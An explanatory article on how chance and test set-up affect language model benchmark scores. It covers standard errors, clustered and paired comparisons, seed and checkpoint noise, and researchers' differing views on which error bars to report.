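# How much chance affects language model benchmark scores

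## What a benchmark score measures and why it varies

Language models are AI systems that generate text and computer code. Researchers test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A model's benchmark score is its average result on the set, usually the percentage of questions it answers correctly. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and buyers, journalists and regulators use them to compare models. These comparisons use percentage points, so a score of 62% is two points above 60%.

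Several things besides a model's ability affect its benchmark score. The same model would score a little higher or lower if the test had other questions of the same kind, or if it answered the same questions again. Repeating the training from another random starting point would produce a model with a different score, and another laboratory that tested the original model with its own software might also get a different score. Whether a two-point lead reflects a difference in ability depends on how large these variations are.

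### From training run to score

A model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, start at random values, and the model then trains on text in a shuffled order. An arbitrarily chosen number called the random seed fixes both the starting values and the order. Changing only the seed produces a slightly different model, and seed noise is the spread of scores among such models. Developers also save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. Checkpoint noise is the fluctuation in scores from one checkpoint to the next, which continues even late in training. Wang (2025) warns in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that training can produce more noise than signal over a small number of steps.

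The tester then has to choose the test conditions, for which there is no standard. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reruns benchmarks independently, compared four public programs for running GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 hard science questions with four options each. No two programs used the same instructions. Their default temperature, which sets how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, ranged from 0 to 1.

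Testing agents, which are models that work through a task by running commands over many steps, requires even more decisions. When CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluated the Chinese model GLM-5.2, it ran the model on its own servers at reduced numerical precision, chose the agent software and limited how much text the model could process. It said that tests through the developer's own online service might give different results. A change in score that comes from the prompt, agent software, hardware or provider is a set-up effect. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran the agent test Terminal-Bench 2.0, up to 6% of tasks failed because of server errors, which were mostly unrelated to the model's ability.

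A language model's answers vary even under fixed conditions. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and draws one at random, so it can give a different answer when asked the same question again. Rerun noise is the spread of scores when the same model answers the same questions again under the same conditions. Some variation remains even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely token, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by public evaluators from nine countries and the European Union. One cause is that providers process requests in batches.

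Only some questions contribute to rerun noise. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 99 recent programming problems to 16 models, five times under each of two prompts. In about 80% of cases a model either solved the problem all five times or failed all five times, so the noise came from the remaining fifth.

A program, or sometimes a second language model, then marks each answer, and the marking can also affect the score. Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond over 16 runs by Epoch AI, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because the marking program gave no points for answers in the wrong format.

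Last comes the average over all questions, and with it the choice of questions. Another team writing a test of the same kind would have written other questions, which the model might have found a little easier or harder. The resulting uncertainty is question-sampling error. (Some papers, Wang's among them, call it data noise, and call rerun noise prediction noise.)

### The standard error and the size of the test

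A standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their mean, calculated as the square root of the average squared distance. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimated score and the value it estimates. For an average over n independent questions, the standard error equals the standard deviation of the individual marks divided by √n, because questions that happen to raise the average are partly offset by others that lower it.

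Suppose that each mark is 1 or 0 and that the model gets a share p of the questions right. Then a share p of the marks lies at a distance 1 − p from the mean, and a share 1 − p lies at a distance p. The average squared distance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p), and so

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. The 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and about 95% of intervals built this way contain the true value. For a model that scores 80%, the standard error is 0.4 (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2) divided by the square root of the number of questions.

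| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Standard error at 80% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (one year's two papers) | competition mathematics | 30 | 7.3 points | ±14 points |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 198 | 2.8 points | ±5.6 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairs to real software | 500 | 1.8 points | ±3.5 points |
| MMLU | general knowledge in many subjects | 14,042 | 0.3 points | ±0.7 points |

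Halving the interval takes four times as many questions, because n is under a square root. The interval also depends on the score. On GPQA Diamond, it is widest for a model at 50%, about ±7 points, and narrows to about ±3 points for a model at 95%. The 80% in the table is a round number and doesn't reflect the state of the art, because most benchmarks now saturate within months (the leading models all score close to the maximum), as a guest and host discuss in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*

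Published standard errors are close to the formula's results. Epoch AI reports a standard error of 2.2 points for GPT-5, which scored 84.5% on GPQA Diamond, and the formula gives 2.6. For Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 73.2%, Epoch AI reports 3.2 points and the formula gives 3.1. A published standard error can be lower than the formula's result when the tester averages several answers to each question, which removes some of the variation between reruns.

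The formula is only rough for a test of 30 questions. A model that answers 29 of 30 correctly gets an interval from 90% to 103%, and one with a perfect score gets an interval of zero width, though the score is still uncertain. Even on a long test, the formula covers only question-sampling error and rerun noise, not seed noise or set-up effects.

### Chance variation and set-up effects

Question-sampling error, rerun noise and seed noise push some scores up and others down by chance, so averaging over more questions, runs or seeds reduces them. A set-up effect shifts every run in the same direction, so averaging over more runs doesn't remove it. For example, if a prompt's wording leads a model to misread certain questions, the model will tend to misread them in every run.

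Anthropic reported that the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024 scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch AI measured an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs. Averaging 16 runs leaves little rerun noise, and the choice of questions cannot explain the gap because both scores are for the same benchmark. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in evaluation settings, but could not identify which ones because testers often do not report their prompt and temperature.

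It is also easy to mistake chance variation for an effect of the settings. When Epoch AI tried various prompts and temperatures with the open model gpt-oss on the same benchmark, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. Repeated runs of a single implementation varied by about as much.

Set-up effects can mislead a tester more on longer tests. Suppose an unlucky prompt lowers a model's score by two points. On 30 questions, that loss is well within the margin of ±14 points. On MMLU, it is about three times the margin, so the tester reports a narrow interval around the wrong value. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found in simulations that the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of questions grew, because adding questions did not reduce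 the error from the choice of prompt and judge (a model that marks the answers). Messing recommends varying the set-up on purpose. A tester who runs several equivalent prompts can measure the spread between their scores, include it in the error bar and reduce the error by averaging across prompts.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

"The true value" can mean two things, which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues formally separate in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026). Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

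In an example from Wang, model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, model B answers 52, and both would give the same answers on every rerun. B is therefore certain to score two higher on these 100 questions. But each model's number of correct answers on a fresh set of 100 would have a standard deviation of about five, so the result is poor evidence that B is better at questions of this kind.

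The arithmetic behind this is short. Let B be the variance of the model's chance of success from one question to the next (some are harder than others), and W the average variance among repeated answers to a single question. With n questions and R answers to each, the squared standard errors are

generalized accuracy: (B + W/R) / n

benchmark accuracy: W / (nR).

More questions narrow the intervals for both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. More runs reduce only the terms with W, so the interval for generalized accuracy can't be narrower than the width set by B and n. With one answer per question, B + W equals p(1 − p), so the basic formula gives the right interval for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy.

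Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, gives results for GPQA Diamond that match what the algebra predicts. Intervals were wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The simple method, which divides the standard deviation of the marks by √n, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but much too wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Running each question several times narrowed the intervals. A generalized linear mixed model, a regression that estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each model, further narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy but required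 more assumptions about the data.

The balance between B and W can differ even between tasks with the same average score. A group of models scored roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one made up of word problems about simple tables and the other about judging whether arguments are logically valid. NIST found that the models were more consistent on each table question, but their success varied more from one table question to another. With equal numbers of questions and runs, the table task would therefore give the more precise benchmark accuracy.

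Zhou and colleagues measured how much the interval for a score on their 99 programming problems depends on whether it is meant to cover new problems or only that fixed set. Treating the five runs as 495 separate questions gives an interval about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set, so the two correct intervals differ by a factor of roughly four. Compared with a single run, unlimited reruns would narrow the interval for new problems by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. These figures come from one benchmark at a low temperature, 0.3. Zhou and colleagues expect rerun noise to matter more at higher temperatures or on a test with more problems of medium difficulty.

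Researchers disagree about which accuracy to report. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, favours accuracy on the fixed set of questions when a tester reports performance on a published benchmark or compares two models on the same problems, since a repeat of the evaluation would use those problems again. Wang accepts the fixed set only where the particular questions matter in themselves, as in a driving test with published questions or a list of important open problems. Wang's position seems to better fit how most people use scores, which is to choose a model for work that is not on the test. Its weakness is that few benchmarks are random samples from a definable population. Zhou and colleagues, who took the newest problems on a programming website, call it an idealisation to treat their own data as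 a sample from a larger population.

Even accuracy that holds on similar questions is not the same as a skill. A textbook chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, uses the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. The formula estimates its accuracy on more questions of the same kind at 86%, plus or minus 3 points. Concluding that the model reasons well requires further evidence, which a narrower interval does not provide. If the questions came from a website in the training data, a precise and repeatable score may reflect memorised solutions.

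Researchers hold three views on which variation an error bar should show, and these views partly address different problems. Some researchers treat the benchmark's questions as a sample and estimate how much a model's score would change on other questions of the same kind. Others compare training runs, because a developer choosing between two training methods needs to know whether the better score would hold up with a different random seed. A third group gives priority to test conditions, arguing that prompts, agent software and hardware can change a score by more than the usual error bar allows.

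## The view that the questions are a sample

Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, wants a benchmark score to measure an underlying skill, and so treats the questions as a random sample from a larger, imaginary population of questions. The score then estimates the model's accuracy across that whole population, and testers can analyse it with the methods that other sciences use for samples.

Miller shows why this matters with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, a set of 5,000 mathematics problems. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, which has 164 programming tasks, and by 2.7 points on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Someone who counted wins would pick Dreadnought, but only Galleon's lead is statistically significant, meaning that its 95% interval (1.2 to 3.8 points) excludes zero. The intervals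 for Dreadnought's leads run from −1.0 to 7.2 points on HumanEval and from −0.7 to 6.1 on MGSM, so chance could explain both.

### Groups of related questions

The basic formula for the standard error requires independent questions, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or repeat a question in several languages. A model that misreads a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong, so ten questions about one passage carry less information than ten questions about ten passages. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for such data:

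clustered error² = basic error² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the mark on question i, s̄ is the average mark, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If marks within a group tend to be high or low together, most of the products are positive and the error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the error is close to what the basic formula gives.

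Miller calculated both the clustered and the basic error for Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 1.34 points and the basic error was 0.44, a ratio of 3.05. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM and 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage. Because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, DROP's 9,622 questions give only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones, and MGSM's 2,500 only as much as about 710.

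The size of the effect depends on how similar the questions in a group are. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small mathematics model on school problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each problem from a template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. With ten templates, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. Grouping matters much less in SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. The standard deviation there was 9.0 points for 40 tasks from two projects and 7.1 points for 40 tasks drawn at random.

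Clustered standard errors also need many groups to work. Qiu tested a similar method to Miller's that resamples whole groups. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one, since a single project can't show how much projects differ. Qiu instead estimates the similarity within groups from other data, such as earlier models' public results, and multiplies the width of the usual interval by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between groups. These wider intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time on the tests with few groups.

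### Small tests

A 95% interval uses a factor of 1.96 because the average of many independent values approximately follows a bell curve, a result known as the central limit theorem. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept that scores need error bars but argue that this approximation fails below a few hundred questions. They simulated 20,000 tests at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions, with known true accuracies. Even at 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

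Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for the usual formula. The Wilson score interval includes every accuracy p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from p rather than from the observed score. The Bayesian interval assumes at first that all accuracies between 0% and 100% are equally likely, updates this with the marks and takes the middle 95% of the result. For a model with 29 of 30 answers correct, both methods give 83% to 99%, while the usual formula gives 90% to 103%. For a model with all 30 answers correct, both intervals start at 89%, while the usual interval has no width.

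The replacements for the usual interval matter most on very short tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. For a model that scores 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the usual interval is 74.4% to 85.6% and the Wilson interval is 73.9% to 85.0%. A difference that small would rarely change a conclusion.

Accurate intervals are harder to get for small tests with grouped questions. In the simulations of Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each group came close to 95% coverage. The simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian methods, because the true accuracies are drawn from the distribution those methods assume. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones.

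### Two models on the same questions

When two models take the same test, an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, and the gap between them changes less than either score. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by subtracting one model's mark from the other's on each question and calculating the standard error of these differences. B, W and R again stand for the question variance, the answer variance and the number of answers per question. If both models have the same B and W, and their chances of success have a correlation r across questions, the squared standard errors of the gap are

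unpaired: 2(B + W/R) / n

paired: 2(B(1 − r) + W/R) / n.

Pairing costs nothing, and Miller recommends it wherever testers have both models' marks on each question.

The gain is largest for models that are nearly identical. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) studied whether compressing a model to make it cheaper to run also makes it less accurate. The two versions typically receive different marks on only about 10% of questions. McNemar's test (1947) uses only those questions and counts how often the compressed version fails where the original succeeded. If the versions are equally good, this should happen about half the time, like heads in coin tosses. For models scoring near 50%, treating the two scores as independent would make the standard error of their difference about 2.2 times too large. With the paired test, Kübler and colleagues could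 attribute a 0.79-point drop in a compressed Llama model to real damage, because chance alone would produce so large a drop only about once in 60,000 times. Across several benchmarks, they could detect drops as small as 0.3 points.

Testers can also work out in advance how many questions a comparison needs, which statisticians call power analysis. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs

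n = 7.85 × v / δ²

questions, where v is the variance of the difference between the two models' marks. Miller sets v at 1/9 and δ at three points, gets 969 questions and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The example contains a slip: Miller derives 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the models, but that correlation gives 1/12 and about 730 questions. It also leaves out rerun noise. With the amount of rerun noise that Miller assumes elsewhere, v rises to 4/9 and a test with one answer per question needs about 3,900 questions. On 198 questions, the same assumptions give a smallest detectable gap of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

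### What repeated answers can buy

Two measurements of how much repeated answers help seem to conflict. In Zhou and colleagues' data, unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's interval by only 14%. But Wang compared many thousands of pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that rerun noise is usually larger than question-sampling error. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, question-sampling error was typically less than half the rerun noise.

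Both can be true because Wang's result concerns paired comparisons. Pairing cancels the difficulty that two models share, but not rerun noise, because each model draws its answers independently. In an invented example, two models both score near 60% on a test of 500 questions. Each model has a question variance B of 0.16 and an answer variance W of 0.08, and the correlation r is 0.75.

| Comparison | Variance from questions | Variance from answers | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for significance |
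|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer each | 0.32 | 0.16 | 3.1 points | 6.1 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 0.32 | near 0 | 2.5 points | 5.0 points |
| Paired, one answer each | 0.08 | 0.16 | 2.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 0.08 | near 0 | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |

Unlimited answers would narrow the interval by 18% for one of these models alone, which is within the range Zhou and colleagues measured, and by 42% for the paired comparison. Wang's figures for HumanEval follow a similar pattern. Two typical models near 50% must differ by 11 points in an unpaired comparison, by 8 in a paired one, and by 2 to 4 in a paired one where the tester averages many answers.

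Temperature also explains part of the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues ran their models at 0.3, while Wang found that rerun noise tends to be larger than question-sampling error at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, question-sampling error was larger at 0.2 and rerun noise was larger at 0.8, but their total was about the same.

This is why Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. The question variance is then 1/12 and the answer variance 1/6. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1. The answer variance disappears, but the question variance rises to 1/4, the same total as before. The tester has gained no precision and can no longer reduce the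 error by averaging repeated answers to each question.

Whether to repeat questions depends on how much a new question costs. If questions were free, the best way to measure one model would be to collect a single answer to as many questions as possible. Zhou and colleagues calculate that, for one model's score, repetition becomes worthwhile on their benchmark once a new, checked problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer. Five answers per problem are optimal when a problem costs roughly 70 to 90 times as much as an answer. Two or three runs are enough to estimate B and W, which a single run cannot separate. A paired comparison can justify more repetition because pairing reduces only the question variance, though each extra round then needs an answer from both models. For the invented pair above, the best number of answers per model is about 1.4 times the best number for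 either model alone.

### How many published differences fall within the error

Zhou and colleagues ranked 16 models on 99 programming problems. Even in a paired comparison, 12 of the 15 gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant, and the top three models were indistinguishable. The share of gaps that were not significant would be lower for models further apart in the ranking or on a longer benchmark. Still, for every model but one, the data were compatible with two to four different ranks.

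Even a very large test may not settle the order of the models. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, analysed 15 older models on MMLU, using 100 questions from each of its 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt. They compared every pair of models and gave each model a range of possible ranks based on how many others were significantly better or worse. When they treated all 570,000 marks per model as independent, every model had a rank of its own. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the ranges overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth. In 27 subjects there was almost no detectable difference between the models. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) similarly reports that all the models were statistically interchangeable on abstract algebra, one of the MMLU subjects.

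Whether subjects should count as a sample is debatable. Qiu found that MATH-500 scores varied far more when the mix of topics and difficulty levels changed from test to test, and that the usual intervals were wide enough when the mix was fixed. If a new edition of MMLU would cover the same 57 subjects, the overlapping ranks overstate the uncertainty. The separate ranks understate it in any case, because 100 wordings of one question are not 100 independent questions. The overlapping ranks are the better guide for anyone using a model in a field that MMLU doesn't cover.

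A paired comparison needs the marks on each question, which readers rarely have. Wang offers a rule of thumb for such cases, that the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. In the invented pair, both are 2.2 points. Under this rule, the difference between two models is statistically significant if it exceeds the margin of a single score's 95% interval. For models near 80%, that margin is about 5.6 points on GPQA Diamond and 3.5 points on SWE-bench Verified. The rule is for one answer per question and is too strict when testers average many answers or compare near-identical models. It is probably too lenient on a test like DROP, because Wang did not adjust for groups of related questions.

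The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports Epoch AI's scores for two leading models of mid-2026. Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of the problems in the hardest tier and GPT-5.5 solved about 75%. Under Wang's rule, with the standard error calculated from the lower score, a 13-point gap is significant if the tier has at least 43 problems. To be significant, the gap would have to be more than 15 points with 30 problems, or more than 8 with 100.

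Some testers point out when a lead in their own results could be due to chance. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, gave Claude Fable 5.1 its highest score yet on GDPval-AA v2, a test of office work, but noted that the model's lead over Claude Opus 5 was within the confidence interval. Error bars also don't always show a 95% interval. On Epoch AI's main benchmark chart, they extend one standard error on each side of a score, which makes them about half as wide, so there can be a clear gap between two bars even when the difference between the scores is not significant.

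The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, lets us count such cases among record holders. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a statistical model that estimates each AI model's capability, with a 90% interval, and each benchmark's difficulty. The intervals reflect how consistently a model performs across benchmarks, a broader source of uncertainty than the choice of questions within one benchmark. In Epoch AI's data, 13 reasoning models set successive records between September 2024 and June 2026. The intervals overlap in 11 of the 12 steps from one record holder to the next. GPT-5 has no interval because it anchors the scale, so the count treats its score as exact. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a significant difference, but if the errors are independent, none of the 11 gains is significant at the 95% level. A paired analysis might show that some of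 them are.

Errors of this size affect short trends much more than long ones. Epoch AI estimates that the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, from 159.3 to 165.8, is as wide as about five and a half months of progress at that rate, so a single new model is weak evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down. Over the whole period the record rose by 26 points, about four times the width of that interval, and fitting a line through 13 models averages out much of their individual error. The slope is still uncertain. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put the rise since the start of 2024 at 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18. Comparisons with earlier models are less reliable, because the interval for LLaMA-65B, from February 2023, is more than 12 points wide, and Epoch AI urges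 caution with any estimate from before 2023.

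## The view that training runs should be compared

Developers often choose between two training recipes, such as two mixtures of web text, by training a small model with each and comparing their scores on a fixed test. They then use the higher-scoring recipe for a much larger and more expensive run. But if retraining with another random seed typically moves a score by a point, a one-point lead is no reason to prefer either recipe. The usual error bar can't show whether the recipe caused the lead, because it leaves out variation between seeds.

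Seed noise matters less to someone buying access to a finished model, because they get the same model that the tester ran, regardless of what a second training run might have produced.

### Ten models from one recipe

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) reported an early measurement of seed noise, made at Meta. They trained ten 7-billion-weight models from scratch on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, so the models differed only in their random starting weights. For each of 13 benchmarks, they calculated the standard deviation of the ten scores at 21 points during training, then averaged the 21 values.

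The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single run. If a developer trains one model with each recipe, the gap between their scores must exceed 1.96 × √2 (about 2.8) seed standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. The table shows this minimum gap for five of the benchmarks, in percentage points. The last column shows the standard error from the choice of questions.

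| Benchmark | Content | Mean final score | Seed standard deviation | Gap needed between two single runs | Standard error from questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | choosing a plausible continuation | 70.1% | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 4.1% | 0.41 | 1.1 | 0.44 |
| MMLU | general knowledge | 25.9% | 0.57 | 1.6 | 0.37 |
| Natural Questions | factual questions | 16.4% | 0.60 | 1.7 | 0.53 |
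| HumanEval | programming | 11.9% | 1.11 | 3.1 | 2.03 |

Madaan and colleagues conclude that seed noise is generally well below the 95% interval. But they compare one standard deviation with the interval's half-width, which is 1.96 standard errors. For MMLU, the half-width is 0.72 points and the seed standard deviation is 0.57. Dividing the half-width by 1.96 gives a standard error of 0.37, which is smaller than the seed noise. The same correction also makes seed noise the larger of the two on BIG-Bench Hard, MATH, Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

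These models were weak. They solved 4% of the GSM8K problems and did little better than chance on MMLU. Madaan and colleagues expect their estimates to hold for longer training, because the spread between seeds stayed roughly constant as scores rose. On HumanEval, though, the spread was 1.75 points at the last checkpoint, which would raise the required gap from 3.1 to 4.9 points.

Much of the noise on MMLU came from the format of the questions. The standard prompt lists four options, and the tester checks which of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability. The ten models had not yet learned to link letters to options, so their scores stayed near the 25% expected from guessing, and the seed probably affected which letters each model picked. Madaan and colleagues removed the list and checked which option's text the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation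 of the question. The average score rose to 37.5%, and the standard deviation across seeds fell from 0.57 to 0.22 points.

The text-completion format is mainly useful early in training. When Madaan and colleagues trained a larger model, its score on standard MMLU jumped after about 800 billion tokens and overtook its score on the completion version. The fully trained Llama 3 70B scored 78.7% on the standard version and 60.6% on the completion version. But scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.92 across 70 finished models, so a developer can use the completion format for early decisions and expect the results to carry over fairly well to the standard version.

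Shortening a test to save money makes its scores vary more between seeds. On 100 HellaSwag questions that other researchers had chosen to represent the whole benchmark, the standard deviation across seeds was 2.06 points, compared with 0.21 on the full benchmark. Two single runs would have to differ by 5.7 points, rather than 0.6, for the seed alone to be an unlikely explanation.

### The signal-to-noise ratio

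Low noise alone doesn't make a benchmark useful, because good and bad recipes may get nearly the same score on it. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, therefore compare the noise with the spread of scores between different models. The researchers, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, define

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score of the models

noise = standard deviation of one model's last n checkpoints / their mean score

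signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise.

The signal is the spread in scores among models trained with similar amounts of computing power. Among models comparable to one with 1.5 billion weights, HellaSwag scores spread over 18% of their mean and the noise was about 0.5%, a ratio of roughly 40. Among models comparable to one with 32 billion weights, the noise was lower, but the spread shrank to 2.8% and the ratio fell to 8. On Minerva MATH, a set of competition problems, the ratio rose from 2 to 10 over the same range of sizes. A benchmark that works well for small models may therefore be a poor choice for large ones, or vice versa.

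The formula uses checkpoint noise because measuring seed noise requires many training runs, whereas developers save checkpoints anyway. To test whether checkpoint noise could substitute for seed noise, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with 1 billion weights, ten with different starting weights and ten with the training text in different orders. Benchmarks with more checkpoint noise also had more noise from the starting weights (R² = 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation) and from the order of the text (R² = 0.86). The same benchmarks therefore tend to be noisy by all three measures, but the correlations don't show that the amounts of noise are equal. Checkpoint noise can help a developer choose a benchmark, but it can't simply replace the seed standard deviation when calculating how large a gap must be.

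The ratio also helps predict whether small experiments lead to the right decision. Heineman and colleagues compared models trained on 25 collections of text, which form 300 pairs. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs that the small models rank in the same order as the large ones. Across benchmarks, decision accuracy correlated at 0.79 with the signal-to-noise ratio, but only weakly with either the signal or the noise alone. The 0.79 may be slightly too high, because they tried more than 20 definitions of signal and kept the one that predicted best. Some simple alternatives, such as the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by their mean, did almost as well.

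### Three ways to raise the ratio

The largest improvement came from changing how answers are scored. Small models solve hardly any mathematics problems, so it is hard to tell from their accuracy which of them is improving. Heineman and colleagues instead used the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. On GSM8K this raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0, and decision accuracy from 46%, which is below chance, to 77%. On the programming test MBPP, decision accuracy rose from 68% to 95%. Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks, though not on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, where plain accuracy already worked about as well.

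Heineman and colleagues measure these gains in decision accuracy, which they define using the same kind of score for the small and the large models. A result of 77% therefore means that small runs often predict which large model will assign the correct answers a higher probability. That model may not be the one that solves more problems.

A second remedy is to drop noisy parts of a benchmark. Heineman and colleagues ranked the 57 subjects in MMLU by signal-to-noise ratio and kept the top 16, which raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Keeping six subtasks of AutoBencher, a test written by a language model, raised decision accuracy by 5 points. Heineman and colleagues suspect that a low ratio can be a sign of faulty questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of questions contain errors, ten were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. That is fairly weak evidence, because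 about seven would be there by chance. Dropping 41 subjects also changes what the test measures, which is acceptable for choosing a recipe but not for reporting a model's general knowledge.

Developers can also average a model's scores over its last few checkpoints instead of using only the final one. When Heineman and colleagues did this for both the small and the large models, decision accuracy on the average of 30 benchmarks rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. This requires only extra testing, but it does not remove seed noise, because all the checkpoints come from the same run.

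### The objection that seed noise leaves out the questions

Wang objects to using the spread between seeds as the standard for significance, because all the models in such an experiment answer the same questions. If those questions happen to suit one recipe, that recipe will tend to win with every seed, and the developer will wrongly conclude that it is the better recipe.

To compare the two standards, Wang took pairs of models that differed only in their training seed and ran a paired test on each pair's answers. If seeds added no error beyond what the test allows for, about 5% of pairs should differ significantly at the 5% level. The share was higher than that on Natural Questions and lower on HellaSwag. Using seed noise in place of the usual error bar can therefore be too strict or too lenient, depending on the benchmark. The figures from Madaan and colleagues fit this pattern. On Natural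 Questions, the standard deviation across seeds is larger than the standard error from the questions, while on HellaSwag it is less than half the standard error.

The developers reply that the usual error bar also misses a source of noise. Heineman and colleagues accept that question-based statistics are important, but found that many benchmarks with little statistical uncertainty still have high checkpoint noise. One example is BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. Only comparing different checkpoints or training runs can reveal this noise.

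Both sides are right about what the other leaves out, and a developer who wants a result to hold for new seeds and new questions needs both kinds of error. With k runs of each recipe and n questions, the squared standard error of the gap is roughly

2s²/k + v/n,

where s is the seed standard deviation and v is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two recipes' average marks. More runs shrink the first term, but only more questions can remove the part of the second that comes from the choice of questions. The sum is slightly too large because a little of the seed noise enters both terms.

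We can estimate the sizes from Madaan and colleagues' figures, using Wang's rule of thumb for the error from the questions. On HellaSwag, two single runs would have to differ by 0.6 points to exceed seed noise, by 0.9 to exceed the error from the questions, and by about 1.1 to exceed the two combined. On Natural Questions, the corresponding gaps are 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0 points. On either benchmark, a developer who used only the smaller error would accept gaps about half as large as the combined error requires.

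Wang does accept comparisons of scores during training when the choice of questions contributes little to the error. In one example, two models trained from the same checkpoint were tested repeatedly on SWE-bench Verified as training continued. The question-sampling error of the gap between their scores was only about a sixth of the noise from the models' answers. With one answer per question, the gap was 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. Averaging the scores for each question over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. This is much like the averaging that Heineman and colleagues recommend, but it keeps a separate score for each question, so the error bar still accounts for the choice of questions.

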